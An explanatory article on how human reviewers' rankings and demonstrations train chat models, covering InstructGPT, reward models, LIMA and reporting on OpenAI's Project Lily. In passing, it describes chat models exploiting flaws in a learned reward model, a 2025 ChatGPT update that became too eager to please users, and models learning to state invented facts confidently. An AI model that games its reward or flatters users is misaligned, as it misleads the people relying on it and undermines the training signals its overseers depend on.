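# How human reviewers grade chat model responses, and how their grades train the model

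## Where human judgement enters chat model training

A chat model is a computer program that produces an answer, called a response, to what a user writes, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA build these programs in stages. First, the model trains on a very large collection of documents, learning to continue text. The company then hires people to help adjust the model so that its responses are useful to the person asking. These people write example answers, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate. They also judge several of the model's own responses to the same prompt by scoring them, choosing the better of two, or putting them in order. Research papers refer to the reviewers who do this judging as labelers, annotators, raters or AI trainers.

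Reviewers' judgements usually change the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company trains a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score that predicts how reviewers would judge it. The company then adjusts the chat model so that its responses get higher scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the whole training sequence for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows written instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. InstructGPT is now a historical system, but its training stages are simple enough to follow one at a time.

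| Stage | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Internet text | Nothing, beyond having written the text | GPT-3, which continues text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts | Write demonstrations | A model that answers instructions |
| Collecting judgements | About 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses each | Rank the responses | A set of comparisons |
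| Reward model training | The comparisons | Nothing further | A model that gives a response a number |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts with no human labels | Nothing further | InstructGPT |

### Pretraining and demonstrations

During pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. No person judges the output at this stage. The resulting model continues a prompt the way internet text tends to continue, which is often not what the user wanted. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a French prompt that requests a short story about a frog travelling back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote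 the story, while the largest GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, as though the prompt were one line on a sheet of school exercises.

To change the model's behaviour, OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. They produced the demonstrations, the judgements and most of the final evaluation. For each demonstration, a contractor received a prompt such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" and wrote the answer a good assistant should give. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations token by token. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on different text and far less of it.

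Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had been trying earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. A recurring notice there informed them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out those with personally identifying information. Customers seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3, which was bad at following them, so the contractors had to write the prompts for the very first models. They invented arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples attached, and composed prompts to match the uses that people had described when they applied for access. This gave the contractors some influence over what the model learned to answer before they had judged any responses.

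### Ranking the model's own responses

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model produces between 4 and 9 responses to one prompt, and one of the contractors ranks them from best to worst. The responses differ because the model picks each token partly at random. For the career prompt, where the user wanted five ideas, one response might offer five slogans, another four good ideas, and a third five decent ideas in a hectoring tone. There is no answer key, so the contractor has to decide which failing matters most.

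The contractor is also not the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI asked the team to infer what the user had intended and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues relied on that inference throughout, and they acknowledge in the longer version of their paper that it may differ from what the user meant.

Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives thirty-six, each recording which of two responses the contractor preferred. Across about 33,000 prompts, this gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many responses each prompt had. Most of the responses came from models that had been through SFT only. A smaller number came from models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, since OpenAI could repeat the later stages.

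### From the rankings to InstructGPT

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model with its last layer removed, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number instead of predicting a token. Training raises that number for the response the contractor ranked higher and lowers it for the one ranked lower. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the chat model with 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Once trained, the reward model can grade responses that no person has read. Its grades are predictions of how these particular contractors would have judged the responses, and they are sometimes wrong.

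OpenAI also used the reward model, and through it reviewers' judgement, to choose the SFT model from the earlier, writing-based stage. Developers often decide when to stop training by testing how well the model predicts examples it has not seen. By that measure, the SFT models got worse after one pass through the demonstrations. But further passes improved both their reward scores and human reviewers' preference for their responses, so OpenAI trained for 16 passes and picked the final SFT model by its reward score.

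Reinforcement learning is the stage that changes the chat model in response to the judgements. It runs as a loop:

1. The training program draws one of about 31,000 customer prompts.
2. The chat model writes a response.
3. The reward model gives the response a number.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chat model's parameters, so that responses with high numbers become more likely and responses with low numbers less so.

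This loop uses no human labels. The contractors' judgements reach the chat model only through the reward model, so if contractors consistently preferred something for a bad reason in their rankings, the loop would train the chat model towards it. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, to limit how much the chat model could exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also mixed in some ordinary pretraining updates, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several public language tests.

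Reviewers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction to its task. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These figures combine the effects of the demonstrations and the judgements. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model comes closer to isolating the effect of the judgements, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons, according to the longer version of the paper.

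Most of the people giving these verdicts had also supplied the rankings that trained the model, so it might have learned only their personal preferences. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate. So the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals. This comparison cannot show whether contractors' preferences are the right target, because the second group were also contractors, hired through the same suppliers.

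### From robot clips to instructions

The judging half of this procedure is older than chat models, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it on simulated robots. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which was better. Using a reward model fitted to the answers, the system learned a backflip, among other things, with about an hour of human time and with people looking at less than 1% of what it did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, with reviewers picking the best of four continuations by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. About 5,000 choices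 were enough to change the style of the model's prose. For summaries the team collected 60,000, but the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which mostly lifted whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some reviewers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their reviewers far more closely and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Reviewers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to summaries written by people 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned from demonstrations alone. Paul Christiano is an author of all three papers and of the InstructGPT paper, which applied the same method to nearly anything a customer might type.

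### Where people still judge

Much of today's reinforcement learning needs no human reviewer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, separates rewards that a program can compute from rewards that a model has learned from human preferences. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. It returns the same result every time and takes almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the chat model may exploit. The guide recommends making a task checkable if possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked by a program and still needs a learned reward model. For example, grading responses to the request for five ideas about a stalled career still requires human judgement.

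NVIDIA's training recipes, published in unusual detail, show this division of labour. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also puts RLHF last of its three reinforcement learning stages, after one with checkable rewards and one on software engineering. The demonstrations have changed even more than the rewards, because other models now write many of them. For questions about company finances, NVIDIA started with 565 questions by human experts and used software to multiply them across companies and years. One model then wrote five candidate answers to each question, and a larger model selected the best. Filtering left 366,243 pairs of questions and answers. When InstructGPT was trained, a contractor would have written the answer, and another might have ranked the candidates.

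The human judgements that remain can also be about other models' responses. For its RLHF stage, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses data that NVIDIA assembled for Nemotron 3 Nano. The data combines HelpSteer3, a collection of human-annotated preferences; a selection from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the responses of two models; and artificially generated safety examples. The reward model is a large language model trained by the HelpSteer3 method, and it compares every pair of responses that the chat model produces to a prompt. Both human collections are older than the chat model, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses from the model in training or a close relative. The training therefore depends on people's preferences among other models' responses also applying to the new model's responses.

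These arrangements change quickly. Months after Nemotron 3 Super, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a substantially redesigned training sequence in which the chat model also learns from several specialised teacher models. People had smaller roles in preparing its demonstrations. For example, data vendors helped put together research questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, while other models supplied the worked solutions.

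OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much shorter account of the company's own practice. It says that OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT's models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. An update in April 2025 added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so ordinary users also began to judge responses, without instructions or screening. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please, and the company thought the new signal had probably contributed.

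Companies also still use paid reviewers. Drawing on leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's summary of his findings, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. They judge whether a response answers the question and has the right tone, and they ignore factual errors unless these are obvious. Point.md's Romanian-language article on the investigation, *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, adds that Anthropic confirmed a similar practice, limited to users who have agreed to it in their settings. The article also notes that the documents do not identify the model that OpenAI is training this way. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell how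 much weight the reviewers' judgements carry beside the automatic checks.

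## Writing an answer and judging answers: what each teaches the model

A reviewer who writes a demonstration gives the model one text to imitate, while a reviewer who judges answers marks one of the model's own responses as better than another, without adding any new text. Because the two kinds of work teach the model different things, a company can't simply replace one with the other.

### What supervised fine-tuning can express

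In SFT, the training program gives the model a prompt, x, and a demonstration made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. It then calculates a number called the loss and adjusts the model's parameters to make that number smaller. For one demonstration:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the demonstration's second token after reading the prompt and the first token. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token in the demonstration a probability of 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token the contractor wrote. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, the total probability of the alternatives falls by the same amount.

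The loss treats all of those alternatives alike. Suppose a demonstration includes the sentence "The film opened in 1994." One model gives every word a probability of 1 except the verb, where it gives "opened" and "premiered" 0.5 each. Another gives every word a probability of 1 except the year, where it gives 1994 and 1984 0.5 each. Both have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, although the first model only varies its wording and the second gets the year wrong half the time. Stiennon and colleagues give this as a reason to train on judgements instead. They also point out that SFT pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

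The model also can't learn from this loss that two different answers are equally good. If a contractor answers the request for five career ideas with a list about finding a mentor, an equally useful list about retraining gets no more credit than gibberish. Collecting several demonstrations for each prompt only partly solves this, because the model then learns to give each kind of answer about as often as the contractors wrote it. A common mediocre answer therefore ends up more probable than a rare excellent one.

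Another problem is that during SFT the model always continues the contractor's words, but when it later answers a user, it continues its own words, including any earlier mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues list this mismatch among the causes of poor output.

Judgements fill some of these gaps because reviewers read what the model wrote. If a reviewer ranks a clumsy response above one with the wrong year, the ranking records that the wrong year is the worse failing. A tie can record that two responses are equally good. But a comparison gives a single verdict on whole responses and doesn't show which words were at fault. The better response may still be bad, and the verdict doesn't include the answer the reviewer wanted.

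This is one reason developers usually start with demonstrations. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser, which it operated by typing commands. The pretrained model could not use the commands, so its responses would have given reviewers nothing useful to compare until people had shown it how to browse.

### Is judging easier than writing?

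If people can recognise a better answer than they can write, a model trained on their judgements could learn to write better answers than the people who wrote its demonstrations. OpenAI ran three experiments relevant to this idea.

In the summarization experiment, the human-written summaries came from Reddit users condensing their own posts. As the previous section described, reviewers preferred the judgement-trained model's summaries to these 61% of the time, partly because the model's summaries were longer and could cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues found that controlling for length lowered the preference by about 5 points, and that reviewers still preferred the summaries of a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers gave the top score to 45% of this larger model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones, and 20% of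 those from an equally large model trained only on demonstrations. So the imitating model did about as well as the people it imitated, and the judgement-trained model did much better. However, the Reddit users were not being paid to meet OpenAI's criteria, so their summaries were fairly easy to beat.

WebGPT is a harder test, because its demonstrators were paid contractors whose instructions were very similar to the reviewers'. They answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, searching the web in the same browser as the model and citing passages they found. Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons of the model's answers, and used about 16,000 comparisons to train reward models. In the best system, a model trained on the demonstrations wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Reviewers preferred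 that answer to a contractor's 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a preference.

Nakano and colleagues concluded that the judgements were essential, since you wouldn't expect a model to pass 50% against the contractors just by imitating them. They acknowledged that it might if it was less erratic than the contractors. The comparison with the demonstration-trained model, before any use of judgements, is more informative. Reviewers preferred the answer picked from 64 to that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. Picking does not change the model that writes the answers, so the demonstration-trained model could already produce better answers than it usually did, and the judgements made it possible to find them. Reinforcement learning, which does change the model, won only 58% of its comparisons with the demonstration-trained model. The gap was wider before the team tuned the demonstration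 training more carefully, so a poorly tuned demonstration-trained model can make judgements seem more valuable than they are.

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model, mentioned in the previous section, was the largest margin of the three. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts had not appeared in training. However, judgements may not be the only cause of the margin. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors wrote the prompts for 11,295 of the 12,725 demonstrations, whereas customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the ranking stage and all of those used in reinforcement learning. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more prompts of the kind in the test than the SFT model was. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. Longer demonstrations on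 customers' prompts might have narrowed the gap.

These results support the idea that judgements can make a model better than its demonstrators, but they don't show that judging takes much less effort. In WebGPT, a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. The full comparison procedure was to read both answers and their references, rate how trustworthy the sources were, mark how well they supported each claim, and then choose, although many of these steps were optional most of the time. Nakano and colleagues had also deliberately made judging easier by having reviewers decide only whether a claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge. Without the references, reviewers would have had to research the question themselves, which is most of the work of writing an answer.

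### How much data each kind of work yields

At those speeds, a contractor can write four demonstrations or make six comparisons in an hour. Ranking several responses at once gives many more comparisons, because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For InstructGPT, the 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs mentioned earlier are roughly 16 to 94 per demonstration.

Both numbers in this ratio need some correction. OpenAI encouraged reviewers to mark ties and then dropped the tied pairs, so the true number of pairs is lower. Some of the 12,725 demonstrations also came from the same piece of writing. A contractor might write one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI would turn these into several training items, each with one example as the answer and the others in the prompt.

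The pairs from one ranking also overlap. If a reviewer puts A above B and B above C, we already know that A ranks above C. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, and identifying one order takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers, about half as many as the 36 pairs in the ranking. OpenAI ran into this problem when it shuffled all the pairs together as though they were independent. The reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new ones worse.

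A fairer comparison would give each kind of work the same number of hours. As a rough estimate from WebGPT's average speeds, the demonstrations took 1,550 hours and the 16,000 training comparisons took 2,670. In those 2,670 hours, people could have produced about 10,700 more demonstrations, for 2.7 times as many in total. Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the demonstrations raised the model's average reward by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a full point corresponds to a 73% preference. If that trend had continued, reviewers would have preferred the new model to the old one about 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning reached 58%, only slightly better. Picking from 64 answers reached 68%, but it requires the model to write 64 answers to every question.

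### How far a thousand demonstrations go

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for relying on demonstrations alone. They trained LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They theorized that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that the later stages mainly teach it which style and format to use when answering users. If that is right, a small set of consistent examples should be enough.

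Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, and Google Bard's 58%. For DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response the other 57% of the time.

Other experiments in the paper support the theory more directly. On a smaller version of LLaMA, using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange demonstrations did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the responses. Filtering the demonstrations for quality, while keeping their number the same, raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer exchanges from 45.2% to 76.1%.

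These results don't show that judgements add little, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models. The 65% reflects differences between those models as well as differences in fine-tuning. A better test would be to train LIMA further on comparisons and see whether it improved.

People's judgements also shaped LIMA before and during training. The Stack Exchange answers were the top-rated ones on the site, each with a score of at least 10 from visitors' votes. Zhou and colleagues decided when to stop training by looking at the model's responses to 50 prompts, because its ability to predict unseen text was a poor guide to the quality of its responses. So LIMA may be better evidence for the value of choosing demonstrations well than for the possibility of training without human judgement.

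Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that good demonstrations are hard to produce in quantity and that LIMA was less reliable than commercial products. An unlucky random sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak response. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Developers have not settled on a thousand demonstrations since then. NVIDIA used 366,243 machine-written question-and-answer pairs for company finances alone, as the previous section described. That doesn't refute LIMA's theory, because such data may be meant to teach a skill rather than a style. The later studies cited in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) are a stronger challenge to relying on demonstrations alone. In several of them, forms of SFT in which the model also learns from its own responses did better than ordinary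 SFT.

### Why reinforcement learning should add nothing, and does

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* is mainly about a narrower puzzle. A company can use the same comparisons in two ways. It can train a reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or it can skip the reward model and train the chat model on the comparisons directly. The first method usually works better, but Swamy and colleagues argue that in theory it shouldn't. The reward model can't contain more information about reviewers' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the responses the chat model writes during reinforcement learning add none.

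They make this precise with a proof that the two routes can end at the same model:

1. Any chat model defines a reward for a response, namely the logarithm of the probability that it would write that response. On the direct route, training looks for the chat model whose rewards, defined this way, best predict the reviewers' choices.
2. On the longer route, training first looks for the reward model that best predicts the same choices. Suppose that it can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the chat model. It then arrives at the same rewards as the direct route.
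3. Reinforcement learning now looks for the chat model that earns a high reward while keeping its responses varied. Under this goal, the best chat model writes each response with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward.
4. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, so e raised to that power is the probability itself. The result is the chat model that the direct route had already found.

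The proof assumes that each stage of training finds the best possible solution. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in InstructGPT.

A method called SPIN pairs each demonstration with a response from the model and trains the model to favour the demonstration. In a simple version of SPIN, the average adjustment can be shown to be exactly the same as in SFT. So, at least in this version, labelling all the model's responses as worse than a person's adds nothing. To teach more than SFT does, someone or something has to distinguish the model's better responses from its worse ones.

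The practical advantage of reinforcement learning must then come from some way that real training departs from these assumptions. Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that, for many tasks, a good answer is easier to check than to produce, as with a sudoku. For the career prompt, "five distinct, practical ideas in a friendly tone" is a fairly simple standard, but a procedure for writing such a list is complicated. A reward model may be able to learn this standard from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the chat models that do well by a simple standard, whereas the direct route has to search among all possible chat models, many of which could fit the same comparisons without having learned anything general.

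To test this against other explanations, they trained openly available models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same optimization method for both routes. They report evidence against three other explanations: that reinforcement learning just keeps the model closer to its starting point, that training on the model's own responses makes the computation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They claim only that their own explanation has the least evidence against it, not that they have completely ruled out the others.

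The claim is about what a model can learn from a limited set of comparisons, and it doesn't depend on people judging quickly. A WebGPT reviewer might spend ten minutes on a comparison and still apply a standard that a reward model can easily learn. But the explanation implies that reinforcement learning should help less on tasks where a good answer is as hard to check as to write.

### Teaching a model to claim what it does not know

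Imitation may also make a model less truthful, even if every demonstration is accurate. Suppose a contractor writes a demonstration that correctly gives the year an obscure band formed. If the model learned the year in pretraining, SFT teaches it to give an answer it already has. If it didn't, SFT still raises the probability of that year. Across many such demonstrations, the model may learn to answer these questions with a confident date, whether or not it has any basis for one. If the contractor writes "I don't know" instead, the model may learn to withhold answers it has. The contractor usually can't tell whether the model learned the fact in pretraining.

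Judgements could correct this because reviewers are judging the model's own answers. A reviewer can rank a correct date first, "I don't know" second and an invented date last. Reinforcement learning would then discourage guesses that tend to be wrong.

One of LIMA's responses looks like a case of imitation going wrong. A user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to quiet it, and the response included a claim to have used an antihistamine on dogs before. Only a person could truthfully write that. This is just one example, and the model could have learned to make such claims in pretraining.

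*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* offers broader but indirect evidence. OpenAI tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and used other models to grade the answers. The table gives the results for models with 175 billion parameters. For the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

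| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to hold back | True and informative, told to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without pretraining updates | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the results fit the argument. SFT made the model's answers true more often, but nearly half of the true ones were uninformative. The two models that also learned from judgements gave true answers even more often, and almost all of those were informative. But when the prompt asked for caution, InstructGPT gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with about 15% for the SFT model, so training on judgements did not make InstructGPT consistently better at holding back.

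TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of the argument about demonstrations, which concerns facts the model has never learned. It includes questions such as what happens if you smash a mirror, where a model may repeat a superstition it has read many times. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to find out what a model knows before SFT, train one copy on demonstrations of facts it knows and another on facts it doesn't, and count how often each invents an answer.

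Even if the argument is right, judgements can help only when reviewers notice that the model has made something up. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT fabricated less than GPT-3, because their reviewers found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

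## What reviewers see, and how their work is checked

A reviewer's chance of noticing an invented fact depends partly on what they see on screen, what they are instructed to do, and how carefully they work. Companies seldom publish these details. The fullest recent description is of Project Lily, OpenAI's review of real ChatGPT conversations. Part of Cox's article about the project for 404 Media, a technology news site, is behind a paywall, so many of the details are free to read only in other outlets' accounts of the article.

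### One task in Project Lily

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, according to the French technology site Clubic in *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*. The task contains a prompt that somebody sent to ChatGPT, and Cox reports that it can include the user's whole conversation. The contractor doesn't see a username, but a "user memories summary" can appear above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

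OpenAI first runs the conversation through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. OpenAI warns, on a page Constantin cites, that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there isn't much context.

Clubic then gives these steps:

1. The contractor reads the prompt and writes one sentence on what the user wants.
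2. The contractor reads and compares four responses from ChatGPT.
3. The contractor notes at least three points that fit or break the behaviour OpenAI intends.
4. The contractor scores each response from 1, for unacceptable, to 7, for hard to improve.
5. The contractor explains the choice in writing.

The Italian site Punto Informatico lists the same steps in almost the same words, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. IBTimes Australia's retelling of Cox's article also mentions the summary of the user's aim, the critique and the seven-point scale, but leaves out the number of responses and the three points. Clubic's smaller details may be slightly off, because it reports about a hundred contractors, while Cox reports hundreds.

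The intended behaviour is mostly about style. According to IBTimes Australia's account of the documents Cox saw, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter users less, use fewer emojis, avoid stock AI phrasing and write in a more restrained, professional way. OpenAI also doesn't want the model to talk as if it were a person. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT may say "I found some information", but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef" or tell a user "I know what that's like".

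Suppose a reviewer sees four responses to the request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and the memory summary mentions that the user is a teacher. The first response praises the user's courage in asking, then gives five sensible ideas. The second gives equally good ideas but claims to know how burnout feels. The third offers five slogans decorated with emojis. The fourth is plain, friendly and specific, but one of its ideas is to apply for a teachers' sabbatical grant that doesn't exist.

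A contractor following the reported guidelines would mark down the flattery, the claim to have felt burnout, and the emojis. The response with the invented grant might well get the highest score, since Project Lily's contractors ignore all but obvious factual errors. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks accuracy. If so, whether the model learns to stop inventing grants depends on that team's work and on how much weight OpenAI gives it.

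Clubic reports that contractors take particular care with medical, legal and financial answers that have no sources. They can quickly spot a missing source without knowing whether the answer is right. But a response could pass this check by citing a source that doesn't support its claim.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it uses the scores. After the article came out, OpenAI pointed Cox to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". The scores might train a reward model, in which case a careless 7 would be one judgement among many thousands. They might also help OpenAI choose responses for SFT, and then the model would learn to reproduce the careless choice token by token. Or OpenAI might use them only to compare versions of ChatGPT, without training on them.

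### The InstructGPT screen

OpenAI disclosed much more about its earlier procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the contractors' task and, in an appendix, shows the screen they worked on.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Project Lily (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Customers trying earlier models, and contractors | ChatGPT conversations |
| Information about the user | Only the prompt | Sometimes a summary of the user's past use |
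| Responses to each prompt | 4 to 9 | 4 |
| Specific observations | Eleven yes-or-no questions about each response | At least three points that the contractor picks |
| Score for each response | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Ranking | Yes, with ties | Not reported |
| Use in training | Rankings train the reward model | Not published |

The memory summary addresses a weakness in the InstructGPT procedure, where contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted from the prompt alone. A teacher and a software engineer who type the same request may need different advice, and the summary sometimes lets a Project Lily contractor tell which of them is asking. Writing down the user's aim may also help, because when a good response gets a 2, anyone checking the work can see whether the contractor misread the prompt or disliked the response.

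The two screens also direct attention differently. An InstructGPT contractor first had to answer questions about each response, such as whether it attempted the wrong task, made something up, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion, and then ranked the responses. A contractor who has just marked a response as containing made-up information is unlikely to forget it when ranking. But the list covers only faults that OpenAI thought of in advance. A Project Lily contractor can comment on anything, including a tone that no checklist describes, but notes that don't mention an invented fact don't show that the contractor looked for one.

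The choice of question can also matter. OpenAI at first asked its InstructGPT contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. It substituted narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content, insulted a protected group, or would be inappropriate from an assistant serving customers. These are easier to answer from the text alone, but they can miss harm that depends on the reader, as when a response gives polite, accurate advice on following someone unnoticed.

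### When a response is better in one way and worse in another

Instructions matter most when a reviewer has to trade one good quality against another. The same appendix includes some of the instructions OpenAI gave contractors for InstructGPT's final evaluation. OpenAI asked them to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained what to do when no response was all three.

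For most tasks, the contractors had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could make an exception if one response was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medical advice, legal advice or a loan application. If two responses were about equally helpful but had different faults, the contractors gave the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the people affected by it. If they couldn't tell, they marked a tie. For borderline cases, the guidance suggested considering which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

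Suppose a user wants a summary of a film. One response covers the whole plot clearly but gets a minor character's job wrong, while another has no mistakes but leaves out the second half. The reviewer should prefer the complete summary, since it is far more useful and the mistake hardly matters. Now suppose the user wants a summary of a tenancy agreement, and the complete response gets the notice period slightly wrong. Under the same guidance, the reviewer should prefer the incomplete but accurate summary, because the subject is legal and a tenant could lose money by relying on the wrong notice period.

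However, OpenAI used this order of priorities only for the final evaluation. It told the contractors who produced the training data to put helpfulness to the user first. They could then have ranked the complete summary of the tenancy agreement highest, and the reward model would have learned from that ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that training the model to put something above helpfulness would have required difficult design decisions, which the team left for later work. It says the team changed the priorities for the evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about.

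So contractors used different standards to train InstructGPT and to grade it. The change probably didn't affect many judgements about harm, because most of the problems on the yes-or-no list were too rare in customers' prompts to show a reliable difference between models. Conflicts between truthfulness and helpfulness were probably more common. On tasks where a response should use only the information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT still made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

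When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's, as you would expect from a model trained to put helpfulness first. The rankings weren't necessarily the cause, because the demonstrations followed the same priorities.

The accounts of Project Lily list many qualities that OpenAI wants in a response but don't rank them. A contractor might have to choose between a useful response that flatters the user and a thin one that doesn't. Without a written ranking, two conscientious contractors could score these responses in opposite ways.

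### Instructions that change

According to Tom's Hardware, a Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. IBTimes Australia, describing the same interview by Cox, says more mildly that the guidelines change frequently and have at times contradicted one another.

OpenAI also revised InstructGPT's instructions during the project, when they were confusing or inconsistent or when the researchers had a better idea of what they wanted to measure. Such changes alone are not a sign of bad management, because instructions ought to change if contractors keep asking how to treat a case that nobody foresaw.

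But revising the guidelines can make old and new scores inconsistent. Suppose the guidelines allow a few emojis in March and forbid them in April. A contractor might give the same response a 6 in March and a 4 in April only because the rule changed. If the company trains the reward model on both scores, the best the model can do is predict a score somewhere between them. The company can avoid this by recording which version of the guidelines applied to each score, or by having people regrade the old responses.

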